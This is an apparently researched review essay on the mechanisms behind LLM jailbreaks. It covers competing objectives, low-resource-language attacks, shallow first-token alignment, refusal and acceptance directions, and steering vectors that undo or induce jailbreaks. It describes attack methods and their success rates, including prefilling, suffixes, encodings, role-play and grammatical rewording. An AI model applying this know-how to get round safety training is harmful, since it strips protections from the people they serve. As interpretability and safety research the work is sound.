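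The best-known theory dates from the first months of ChatGPT, when users were sharing jailbreaks on social media. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of safety training failures.

Wei and colleagues called one way that safety training fails "competing objectives." Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against one another, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring instructions that look harmless. Instruction-conflict attacks work this way, and Wei and colleagues explain popular role-play attacks similarly.

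The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's main training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. It may learn from web pages how to read a cipher but never see an example of refusing a request written in that cipher, so it answers such a request like any other.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to build attacks, and tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 harmful requests. They also altered some attacks to see what made them work. Instructions that discouraged refusal succeeded on 25% of the requests with GPT-4, and on none when the researchers reversed the instructions. The success rate of another attack, which specified how the answer should open, fell from 22% to 6% with a neutral opening. This second result is only suggestive, because the drop is from seven requests to two.

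The results for encoding fit mismatched generalisation well. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoded requests and complied with 3% of them. GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%.

A single attack can also exploit both causes. On Claude, two instruction-conflict attacks succeeded on 0 and 5 of the 32 requests, and an encoding attack succeeded on 12. Used separately, the three attacks could have succeeded on at most 17 different requests. An attack that combined them succeeded on 21, including at least four on which each attack alone had failed.

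Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, yet for each of the 32 requests some other attack worked. This may not be evidence that role-play has its own mechanism, because Claude also refused a harmless request written as a role-play attack. It may have learned only to refuse that format, without the training fixing any weakness that other attacks exploit.

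Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation as "indirect" because they couldn't look inside these models. Their experiments show that both ideas help find attacks, but don't show what the attacks do to a model's activations.

Later researchers have kept and refined the two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates them to the domains of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination is too unlike anything in safety training. But several weak conflicts might also add up to a strong one, so we can't tell from a successful combination which cause was at work.

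### What weakens in other languages

Translation is a better test of mismatched generalisation because it keeps a request's meaning while moving it into languages that safety training covers less. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) gave three models 385 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each, in 18 languages. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists. With Llama 3.1 8B, translated harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time in the tier with the most text and over 70% of the time in the two tiers with the least.

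Ifebi and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the harmful requests from their harmless twins, to test whether the models failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway. In the top three tiers, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the third tier, where success rates were already high, the models therefore still represented the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to produce a refusal. In the lowest tier, the harm signal itself faded, and for two languages the probes were close to guessing in the late layers.

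The harm signal also pointed in different directions in different languages. Its angle from the English harm direction was 40 to 65 degrees for languages in the top tier and close to 90 degrees for those in the lowest. If the refusal mechanism responds only to the English harm direction, a harm signal of strength 2 contributes 2 × cos 50° ≈ 1.29 along that direction at an angle of 50 degrees, but only about 0.10 at 87 degrees.

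These results suggest how one cause in training can produce several mechanisms in the network. A hypothetical model refuses when the product of its harm signal and the strength of the link from harm to refusal is at least 1. Its safety training was in English, and the link is weak in languages A and B. In B, the model also barely detects harm.

| Language | Harm signal | Link to refusal | Product | Product if we restore the link to 0.8 |
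|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 (refuses) | 1.60 (refuses) |
| A | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.54 (complies) | 1.44 (refuses) |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 (complies) | 0.16 (complies) |

The failures in languages A and B both come from a lack of safety examples, and a developer might fix both by adding examples in each language. But someone who repairs the network directly has to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing in both languages, and in B they also have to improve the detection of harm. "Safety training didn't reach this language" correctly explains both failures but doesn't distinguish them.

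It is less certain whether real models fail in these two ways. A probe can score well on a weak signal if the signal is consistent, and Ifebi and colleagues classified both the harm signal and the refusal signal as weak in most layers. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), but in Qwen they tended to have a stronger one (+0.53).

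Ifebi and colleagues propose a third mechanism, in which prompts that mix two languages disrupt the model's identification of the language. They infer this from the attack's steady success across tiers. Their probe scores and angles come from plain translation rather than from mixed-language prompts, and they haven't yet tested whether resetting activations restores refusal.

### Safety training that is a few words deep

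The opening of an answer mattered in several of Wei and colleagues' attacks. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that this shortcut underlies many vulnerabilities.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose safety training lowers the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. Harmful answers become rare, at 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. But if an attacker gets that first token into the response, the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

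Training can easily stop at this point. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that further training could penalise.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. They then took the version without safety training and started its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, so a few opening words reproduced much of the effect of safety training.

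They also compared the two versions' predictions token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a token and q is the probability the original model gives it. Suppose the only options are to refuse or to help. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the original model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.64 bits. If the models agree, it is 0. In both model families tested, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

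As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, using 256 harmful requests. This reduced the success of three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, on two sets of requests | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
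| Attacker varies how the model samples tokens, on two sets | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The model lost little of its general usefulness: its win rate against a reference model went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Of these attacks, only optimised suffixes change the prompt, so only they are jailbreaks in the strict sense. The remedy also worked less well on suffixes, removing only half of the successes on one set of requests, compared with over 90% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues extend the theory to attackers who retrain the model, but they don't test role-play, persuasion, encoding, translation, splitting or multi-turn attacks. They claim only that shallow training helps explain many vulnerabilities, and they allow that safety may have other kinds of depth.

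The shallow-training theory has trouble explaining why encoded requests work. If a model doesn't recognize an encoded request as harmful, nothing would trigger a refusal at any point in its answer. Shallow training explains why a model continues once it has started to comply, but not why it starts. One attack might hide the harm to get the model to start, while another might outweigh the refusal, so this single shortcut in training is also compatible with several mechanisms.

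Later work has found ways to extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in a staged order suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but appears mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model may therefore still represent the harm when its training no longer makes it stop.

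### Dispositions without deliberation

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), gives "shallow" a broader meaning. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. People can often settle such conflicts by weighing the norms, as when someone judges that preventing a serious accident matters more than keeping a promise. Millière argues that safety training gives a model only a separate disposition to follow each norm, so when norms conflict, the model acts on whichever disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly.

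Millière argues that many attackers' stories are plausible, and that the conflict would remain even if the stories were true. Models can also recognise the far-fetched ones when asked. These points count against the objection that models simply don't notice how absurd the stories are.

Millière's theory allows for more than one cause. He sorts attacks into four groups and holds that each involves "a different mechanism". The groups are disguising the request, giving examples of harmful answers, assigning the model a role, and exploiting a conflict of norms. He considers the last the core of many successful attacks, and accepts that deliberation would not stop all the others. Lack of deliberation explains why nothing corrects a failure, but the failure itself may start in different ways.

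Millière argues that better general reasoning does not make models deliberate reliably about norms, even reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He shows examples in which one such model, DeepSeek R1, raises safety concerns in its reasoning but still gives a harmful answer. OpenAI's o1 did better than the older GPT-4o on one benchmark, but still failed against 28% of attacks.

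The strongest recent support comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), in which Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four open models. A probe on the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written any visible thoughts, predicted with up to 88% accuracy (averaged over refusals and compliances) whether the model would finally refuse. This result alone could just mean that most requests are easy to judge.

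They therefore also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and about 0.44 when one differs. The average was below 0.2 in every model, so all eight answers must have agreed more than half the time. Switching reasoning on didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and one refused more of both.

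Ri and colleagues didn't compare plain requests with jailbroken ones, and their largest model has about 20 billion parameters. In contrast to their results, *AI Security Leaderboard* found that higher reasoning levels generally made hosted commercial models harder to jailbreak. This would count against Millière if the extra reasoning helped the models notice attacks, but not if a separate monitor was reading their reasoning. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. In *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), such attacks nearly always succeeded on unprotected models, but succeeded at most 15% of the time once the researchers added layers of defence.

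Millière recommends rewarding models for reasoning about safety itself. *SAVeR²* (2026) does this and reports significant safety gains on two benchmarks. But Ri and colleagues found that earlier training methods with the same aim mostly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, without making them deliberate more. To show that a model deliberates, researchers would need to show that changing its reasoning changes its answer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) provides some evidence that early reasoning has this influence, since steering only the first few steps reduced jailbreak success.

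Millière's claim holds up well for smaller open models, whose reasoning mostly continues from a decision they have already made. It is too early to extend the claim to the best commercial models.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the cause of jailbreaks in the mathematics of the network. A model turns the tokens of a prompt into numbers, which can in principle be changed slightly even if no real words match the result. Some small changes affect the harmful meaning the model detects in the prompt, while others affect whether it answers or refuses. A refusal-escape direction (RED) is a direction of change that shifts the model towards answering without altering the harmful meaning, at least when the change is very small.

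Let g be the direction in which the model's tendency to answer rises fastest, and let u be a direction of length one along which the harmful meaning changes. Then the refusal-escape direction is

g − (g·u)u,

which is the ablation formula again. If g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Moving 0.1 along the second axis raises the tendency to answer by 0.4 and leaves the harmful meaning alone. If refusal depended only on harmful meaning, g would lie along u and the result would be zero. (The full definition allows several harm directions, which may vary with the prompt.)

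Chen and colleagues prove that the refusal-escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Tracing influence backwards from the final layer to the prompt identifies these contributions. At the final layer, the direction that separates answering from refusing may not line up fully with harmful meaning, and any part that doesn't is called the terminal source. Each operation along the way back can also be a leakage source, meaning that it lets other features of the prompt alter how harmful meaning affects the answer. The contributions can sum to zero, so a model can have several sources but no refusal-escape direction for a given prompt.

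The sources' contributions add up exactly to the total effect, however large or small each one is. Researchers can use the proof to divide up the effect, but they need experiments to find out which sources jailbreaks use.

A second theorem says that removing these directions can conflict with keeping the model useful. It has three main conditions:

- The relevant functions are analytic, an especially strong kind of smoothness, across a connected region that contains both harmful and harmless prompts.
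- The network must remove the directions completely for the harmful prompts and produce exactly the required behaviour for the harmless ones.
- The functions needed for these two jobs are not the same function.

No single setting of the network can then do both jobs, because an analytic function's values on one small interval determine its values everywhere else in the region. For example, if f(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, then f(x) must also be 2x between 2 and 3, so it can't be x² there.

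The theorem depends on the word "exactly". A polynomial, which is analytic, can approximate 2x on the first stretch and x² on the second as closely as we like, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that is nearly safe and nearly as useful as before. Chen and colleagues accept that suppressing the directions below some threshold may be enough in practice. They also don't prove that real models meet the third condition.

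Chen and colleagues studied five models and five attack methods, including optimised suffixes and rewritten requests, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each pairing. They padded each plain prompt with blank tokens to match the length of its jailbroken version, then moved gradually from one to the other. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. They think this helps explain competing objectives, since the terminal source lets something other than the harmful request affect whether the model answers.

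This result is weaker than it looks because they didn't measure harmful meaning independently. They assumed that whatever affects refusal of the plain prompt is its harmful meaning, and that the blank tokens contribute nothing to it. If an attack keeps the original request word for word and only adds text, all the movement is in the added positions, so the whole shift counts as refusal-escape by construction, even if the added text made the model represent the request as harmless.

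The theory therefore doesn't yet challenge the view that jailbreaks work by lowering perceived harmfulness, although it describes a different process. It also doesn't establish a single mechanism, because "refusal-escape direction" covers any change that moves the model towards answering and preserves harmful meaning, and two jailbreaks could do this through different sources. A claim about jailbreaks would pass the stringency test only if researchers named the source in advance and measured harm separately. Chen and colleagues propose better measures of harm, comparisons with failed jailbreaks and harmless rewordings, and tests of whether suppressing particular sources makes jailbreaks fail.

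## Steering experiments that point to a shared mechanism

Steering experiments are the main evidence for the single-mechanism view. In the most important ones, researchers measured how one type of jailbreak changes a model's activations, subtracted that change while the model processed a different type of jailbreak, and found that the model usually refused again.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each token of the fixed text between the instruction and the answer, which gave them many candidate directions. They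 tested these on a second set of instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Ablating this direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous. Ablating the direction barely changed most models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, though accuracy fell on a test of truthfulness.

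Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results for Llama 2 make it doubtful that the direction is necessary. Llama 2 comes with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, which includes safety guidelines. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 requests without the system prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. Evidently, something in the model could still prevent a harmful answer after the direction was removed.

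These experiments used plain requests, but Arditi and colleagues also examined one real jailbreak, an optimised suffix for their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They tested 128 harmful requests on their own, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random string, but the suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

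Arditi and colleagues traced this fall to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they drew on the suffix instead. This is a good start on a mechanism because it describes how a prompt lowers the activation. But it covers only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Andy Zou and others, who found that suffixes barely affected a model's representation of harm. They also admit that they don't know what their direction represents, and it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

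Their method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### The acceptance direction

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. They reduced each activation to the two dimensions in which a set of harmful and harmless prompts varied most, and marked the centre of each group. The direction from the harmful centre to the harmless one is their acceptance direction. In Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests lay 85.0 units from the harmless centre along this direction. Jailbreaks moved them closer:

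| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Distance left when the attack failed | Distance left when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 72.6 | 45.5 |
| Automated search over the whole prompt | 74.9 | 46.1 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 37.5 | 28.9 |

Within each type of attack, the successful prompts had moved further than the failed ones. Lin and colleagues then changed the suffix search to reward movement in this direction, and the success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%. So moving a prompt in this direction seems to help it succeed.

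Across different types of attack, no single threshold along the acceptance direction separates success from failure, since rewritten prompts that failed ended up closer to the harmless centre than suffixes that succeeded. Some of these failures may be misleading, because Lin and colleagues count off-topic answers as failures, and rewriting a request may have removed its harmful meaning. On Gemma 7B, failed rewritten prompts ended up slightly closer to the harmless centre than successful ones (33.9 against 35.9), which Lin and colleagues attribute to the model's poor separation of harmful from harmless prompts.

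### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

Ball and colleagues made the broadest comparison of jailbreak types, covering 26 types, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. Four of the models (Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen 14B and MPT 7B) are fairly easy to jailbreak. The other three, all Llama models, resisted most of the attacks. Ball and colleagues built jailbreak vectors only for types that worked well enough on a given model, which left 12 to 14 types for each susceptible model and two or three for each Llama model.

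In the susceptible models, the mean cosine similarity between jailbreak vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and every pair had a positive similarity. Ball and colleagues built two control vectors to check whether this was only because the models' activations tend to point in similar directions. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy statements with sad ones. Both were clearly less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the difference was smaller in MPT.

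They then took up to 20 successful examples of each type, so the success rate before steering was 100%. From these, they subtracted the other types' vectors at a middle layer. On average, 0.1% to 4.5% of the jailbreaks still succeeded in the susceptible models, and 0% to 14% in the Llama models. The vector from optimised suffixes worked against role-play, and vectors from readable prompts worked against suffixes.

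A random vector of the same length was much less effective than a jailbreak vector, but it still stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks in the susceptible models. It sometimes did so by disrupting the text until the model no longer addressed the question, whereas jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals.

Ball and colleagues also added the vectors to plain harmful requests. Vicuna 13B then gave harmful answers to between 34% and 83% of the requests, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. The vectors can therefore be used to cause jailbreaks as well as undo them.

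The effect depended on the layer. At layer 4 of Qwen, subtracting a jailbreak vector left 63% to 74% of jailbreaks working, only slightly better than the 77% left by subtracting a random vector. Steering of any kind tends to work best in the middle layers, so the weak effect at layer 4 isn't evidence that the jailbreaks differ early on. But the similarity appeared at a depth where the effects of separate early causes could already have merged.

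Subtracting the vectors also made the models less capable. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the Vicuna models and MPT lost up to 2.8 percentage points, the Llama models up to 5, and Qwen 16. Qwen was also the model in which steering stopped almost every jailbreak, so part of that success may come from disrupting the model generally rather than from an effect specific to jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that better-tuned steering might reduce these losses.

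The choice of attacks matters more for the single-mechanism view. Ball and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues' collection but left out two standard encodings, attacks that need a system prompt, and multi-turn attacks. They included milder ways of disguising words, but these succeeded too rarely to yield useful vectors. Most of the remaining attacks use role-play or instructions that conflict with refusing. If any family of attacks works by a separate mechanism, encoding is a likely candidate, and these experiments barely tested it. Ball and colleagues also suggest that prompts with many examples may work through quite different processes.

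### Harm suppression as the common mechanism

Ball and colleagues propose that the shared mechanism is harm suppression, the loss of perceived harmfulness. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with nearly the same words and sentence structure, then built the harmfulness direction from these pairs.

Two measurements support the proposal. The jailbreak vectors had moderately high negative cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction in every susceptible model except MPT. At the end of the instruction, successful jailbreaks also generally had lower cosine similarity with that direction than plain requests did. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

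However, the size of the fall didn't match the success rate. Two attacks that hide the request among unrelated tasks reduced harmfulness most but were not the most successful. In Qwen, one role-play attack succeeded about 96% of the time with a fairly small reduction in harmfulness. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that harm suppression may not be the only mechanism.

This mismatch is weak evidence against harm suppression, because they averaged the falls over successful jailbreaks only. Suppose a model stops refusing when its harmfulness reading falls by at least 0.2. One attack lowers the reading by 0.25 on every request, so it always succeeds. Another lowers it by 0.5 on a third of requests and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so it succeeds a third of the time. Averaged over successes only, the less successful attack shows the larger fall, even though both work by the same mechanism.

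A better test was to remove the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and steer with what remained. If the vectors worked only by restoring harmfulness, the remainder should do no better than a random vector. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded after steering:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
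| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(The middle figure for Llama 3 8B is the average of Ball and colleagues' results for its individual vectors. Their summary table gives 35.4%, which repeats the Llama 3.2 figure.)

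Without harmfulness, the vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector in both Vicuna models and Llama 2. They lost about half in Qwen and Llama 3.2, a fifth in Llama 3, and 3% in MPT. Harmfulness therefore accounts for much of the effect in most of these models, but not all of it in any. The Llama figures come from only 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between attacks. In Vicuna 13B, the remainder of the vector from an attack that restricts the style of the answer still stopped nearly 90% of jailbreaks, while the remainder of the vector from an attack that supplies examples did no better than a random vector. The vectors therefore differ in how much they contain besides harmfulness.

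MPT may be a real exception, or the harmfulness direction may be a poor measure in that model. When Ball and colleagues steered the models with this direction on a harmless question about social change, MPT's output included a refusal to take sides but then answered the question, whereas their examples from the other three susceptible models are refusals.

### What a successful reversal shows

A vector that restores refusal may have forced it by a separate route instead of undoing what the jailbreak did.

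Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need, using refusal as their main example. If changing the activations changes refusal, that shows the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. They call a vector that steers well a control handle, which may mix several concepts and need not correspond to anything the model normally uses. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

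Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse even harmless questions, so it can force a refusal where there is no jailbreak to undo. Suppose a model refuses when its harm signal is at least 1, and a plain harmful request gives a signal of 2. An encoding attack lowers the signal to 0, so its vector is a change of −2. A role-play attack leaves the signal at 2 but raises the level needed for refusal to 3. Subtracting the encoding vector from the role-play prompt raises the signal to 4, and the model refuses even though role-play never lowered the signal.

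The reverse would fail in this example, because subtracting the role-play vector wouldn't restore the signal that encoding removed. Ball and colleagues found that vectors worked in nearly every pairing, which suggests that each vector they tested contains something that pushes the model towards refusal when subtracted. This similarity would be hard to explain if jailbreaks had nothing in common, but the jailbreaks could still differ in what made them succeed.

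Vectors that point in different directions can also have the same steering effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For example, if a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers, then (1, 0) and (1, 3) steer it identically, although their cosine is 0.32. In two models, they used two methods to extract vectors for traits such as politeness. The paired vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on the output. They didn't test refusal, and similar effects are weaker evidence if both are small, but the mathematical point applies to any steering experiment.

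Ball and colleagues' direct readings of harmfulness avoid the problem of forced refusals, since they record what the jailbreaks did without steering. But the cosine with the harmfulness direction can fall either because the activation contains less harmfulness or because the rest of the activation has grown. Suppose the first number in an activation measures harmfulness. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine with the harmfulness direction is 3/5 = 0.6. If a jailbreak adds a long story and the activation becomes (3, 7.2), its length is 7.8 and the cosine drops to about 0.38, although the amount of harmfulness is still 3. This may matter less than it seems, because models rescale activations before most of their computations, and harmfulness would then make up a smaller share of the rescaled activation. Reporting both the amount and the cosine would show which one had changed.

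Newer work also casts doubt on harm suppression as a mechanism common to all jailbreaks. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal signals separately in Llama-3.1-8B. A successful role-play attack suppressed refusal but not harmfulness, an attack using computer code suppressed both, and an attack that rewrote the request suppressed harmfulness but not refusal. The last result counts against even the weaker claim that every jailbreak lowers the refusal signal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that attacks suppress some safety-related attention heads while other representations of harm persist.

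These results don't necessarily contradict Ball and colleagues' measurements. Chua and colleagues found the clearest separation at layer 27 of 32, whereas Ball and colleagues worked in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12. Ball and colleagues also computed their harmfulness direction with nearly the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction, differing mainly in which token they read. The loss of harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore have been partly a loss of refusal.

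### Why the vectors stay similar without harmfulness

The harmfulness direction explained much of the jailbreak vectors' steering effect but little of their similarity. When Ball and colleagues removed this direction, the cosine similarities between the vectors fell only slightly.

We can work out what to expect. If two vectors have a cosine of s with each other, and each has a cosine of −c with the harmfulness direction, then removing that direction changes their cosine to

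(s − c²) / (1 − c²).

If s is 0.6, which is typical of Ball and colleagues' vectors, and c is 0.4, the new cosine is 0.44/0.84, or about 0.52. With the same s, it reaches 0 only when c is about 0.77. So a moderate overlap with harmfulness would leave most of the similarity in place, as they found.

The earlier four-number example, in which encoding and role-play shared only a lost refusal signal, also gave a cosine of about 0.6, but the similarity in that example vanished once we removed the shared signal. Real jailbreak vectors fit the example only if Ball and colleagues did not remove all of the shared signal, or if the vectors also share something else.

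The removal may well be incomplete, because a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. The shared part could also be a refusal signal distinct from harmfulness, and models may have several refusal directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. In that case, jailbreaks could have different early causes and still produce similar vectors.

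The jailbreak vectors may be similar partly because most jailbreak prompts surround the request with extra text and instructions, which plain requests don't have. The control vectors can't rule this out, because neither an Italian translation nor a happy statement adds that kind of text. A stricter control could use prompts already in the collection. In Vicuna 13B, one instruction-conflict attack succeeded on 84% of requests, and a version with its instructions reversed succeeded on 5%. If the reversed version's vector were just as similar to the other jailbreak vectors, much of the similarity would be unrelated to success.

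### Harm or phrasing

Grammar can affect refusal too. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and statements. They gave 16 models ten tries at each version and counted a success if any try produced a harmful answer. In every model, the most effective form raised the success rate, with increases ranging from 15 to 71 percentage points.

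In the models probed, a simple classifier trained on commands told harmful from harmless requests about 70% of the time. That isn't very accurate, but the accuracy didn't fall when the grammatical form changed, so the models hadn't simply stopped recognising harm.

To find out how grammar affects refusal, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B that feed into Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They found one that is more active for commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful non-command request that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features by the same amount produced refusals only 18% of the time.

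The 100% figure overstates how much this feature normally matters, because Klerings and colleagues chose to amplify it enough to push the refusal signal past its usual level for refusal. Suppressing the feature had a smaller effect. The model answered 23 of 100 harmful commands that it normally refused, and only 8 of the answers were harmful. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on harm and grammatical form together. Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, but they found no sign that the command form alone makes the model refuse everyday requests.

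Training data probably explains much of this. In three open datasets used to train chat models, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts analysed, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on safety examples phrased only as commands, the most effective grammatical form succeeded on 85% of requests. With safety examples in varied forms, that fell to 8%. But the success rate of commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because fewer of the safety examples were commands.

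Other superficial features seem to matter less. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested alarming words instead of grammar. When the researchers removed these words from harmful requests, the model still refused every request, and its harm signal hardly changed. The words mainly affected harmless requests, with the model refusing 59% when they were present and 8% when they were removed. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers had found a low cosine between harm and refusal and concluded that the two were separate features. They later attributed much of that result to refusals of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

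We therefore can't tell from low activation along the refusal direction whether a jailbreak hid the harm or just changed the phrasing. When Ball and colleagues defined their harmfulness direction, they controlled for phrasing by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure. But a jailbreak changes the phrasing again, which could also change the activation along that direction.

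Researchers could test for harm suppression by adding the same jailbreak wording to matched harmless requests. Suppose that, without the wording, harmful requests score 2 on the harmfulness direction and harmless ones score 0, and that the wording lowers the harmful requests to 1. If it also lowers the harmless ones to −1, the gap is still 2 and harm is no harder to detect. If the harmless ones stay at 0, the gap has halved, as harm suppression predicts.

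## Experiments that split refusal into parts

If refusal has several parts, two jailbreaks could defeat different ones. Steering experiments treat refusal as a single thing that a jailbreak turns off and a vector turns back on, so other experiments split it into parts.

### Detecting harm and refusing

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmless ones it answered, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests the model answered without any jailbreak and harmless requests it refused.

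Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The fixed markers that close a user's turn lie between these two tokens. Models refuse far less when the markers are missing, so they thought refusal might form there.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. The activations of harmless requests that the model refused moved the other way. So activations seem to be sorted by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model refuses.

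Subtracting average activations at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the end of the prompt gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so this test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require opposite answers. They describe a request to the model and ask whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

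| Request described | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

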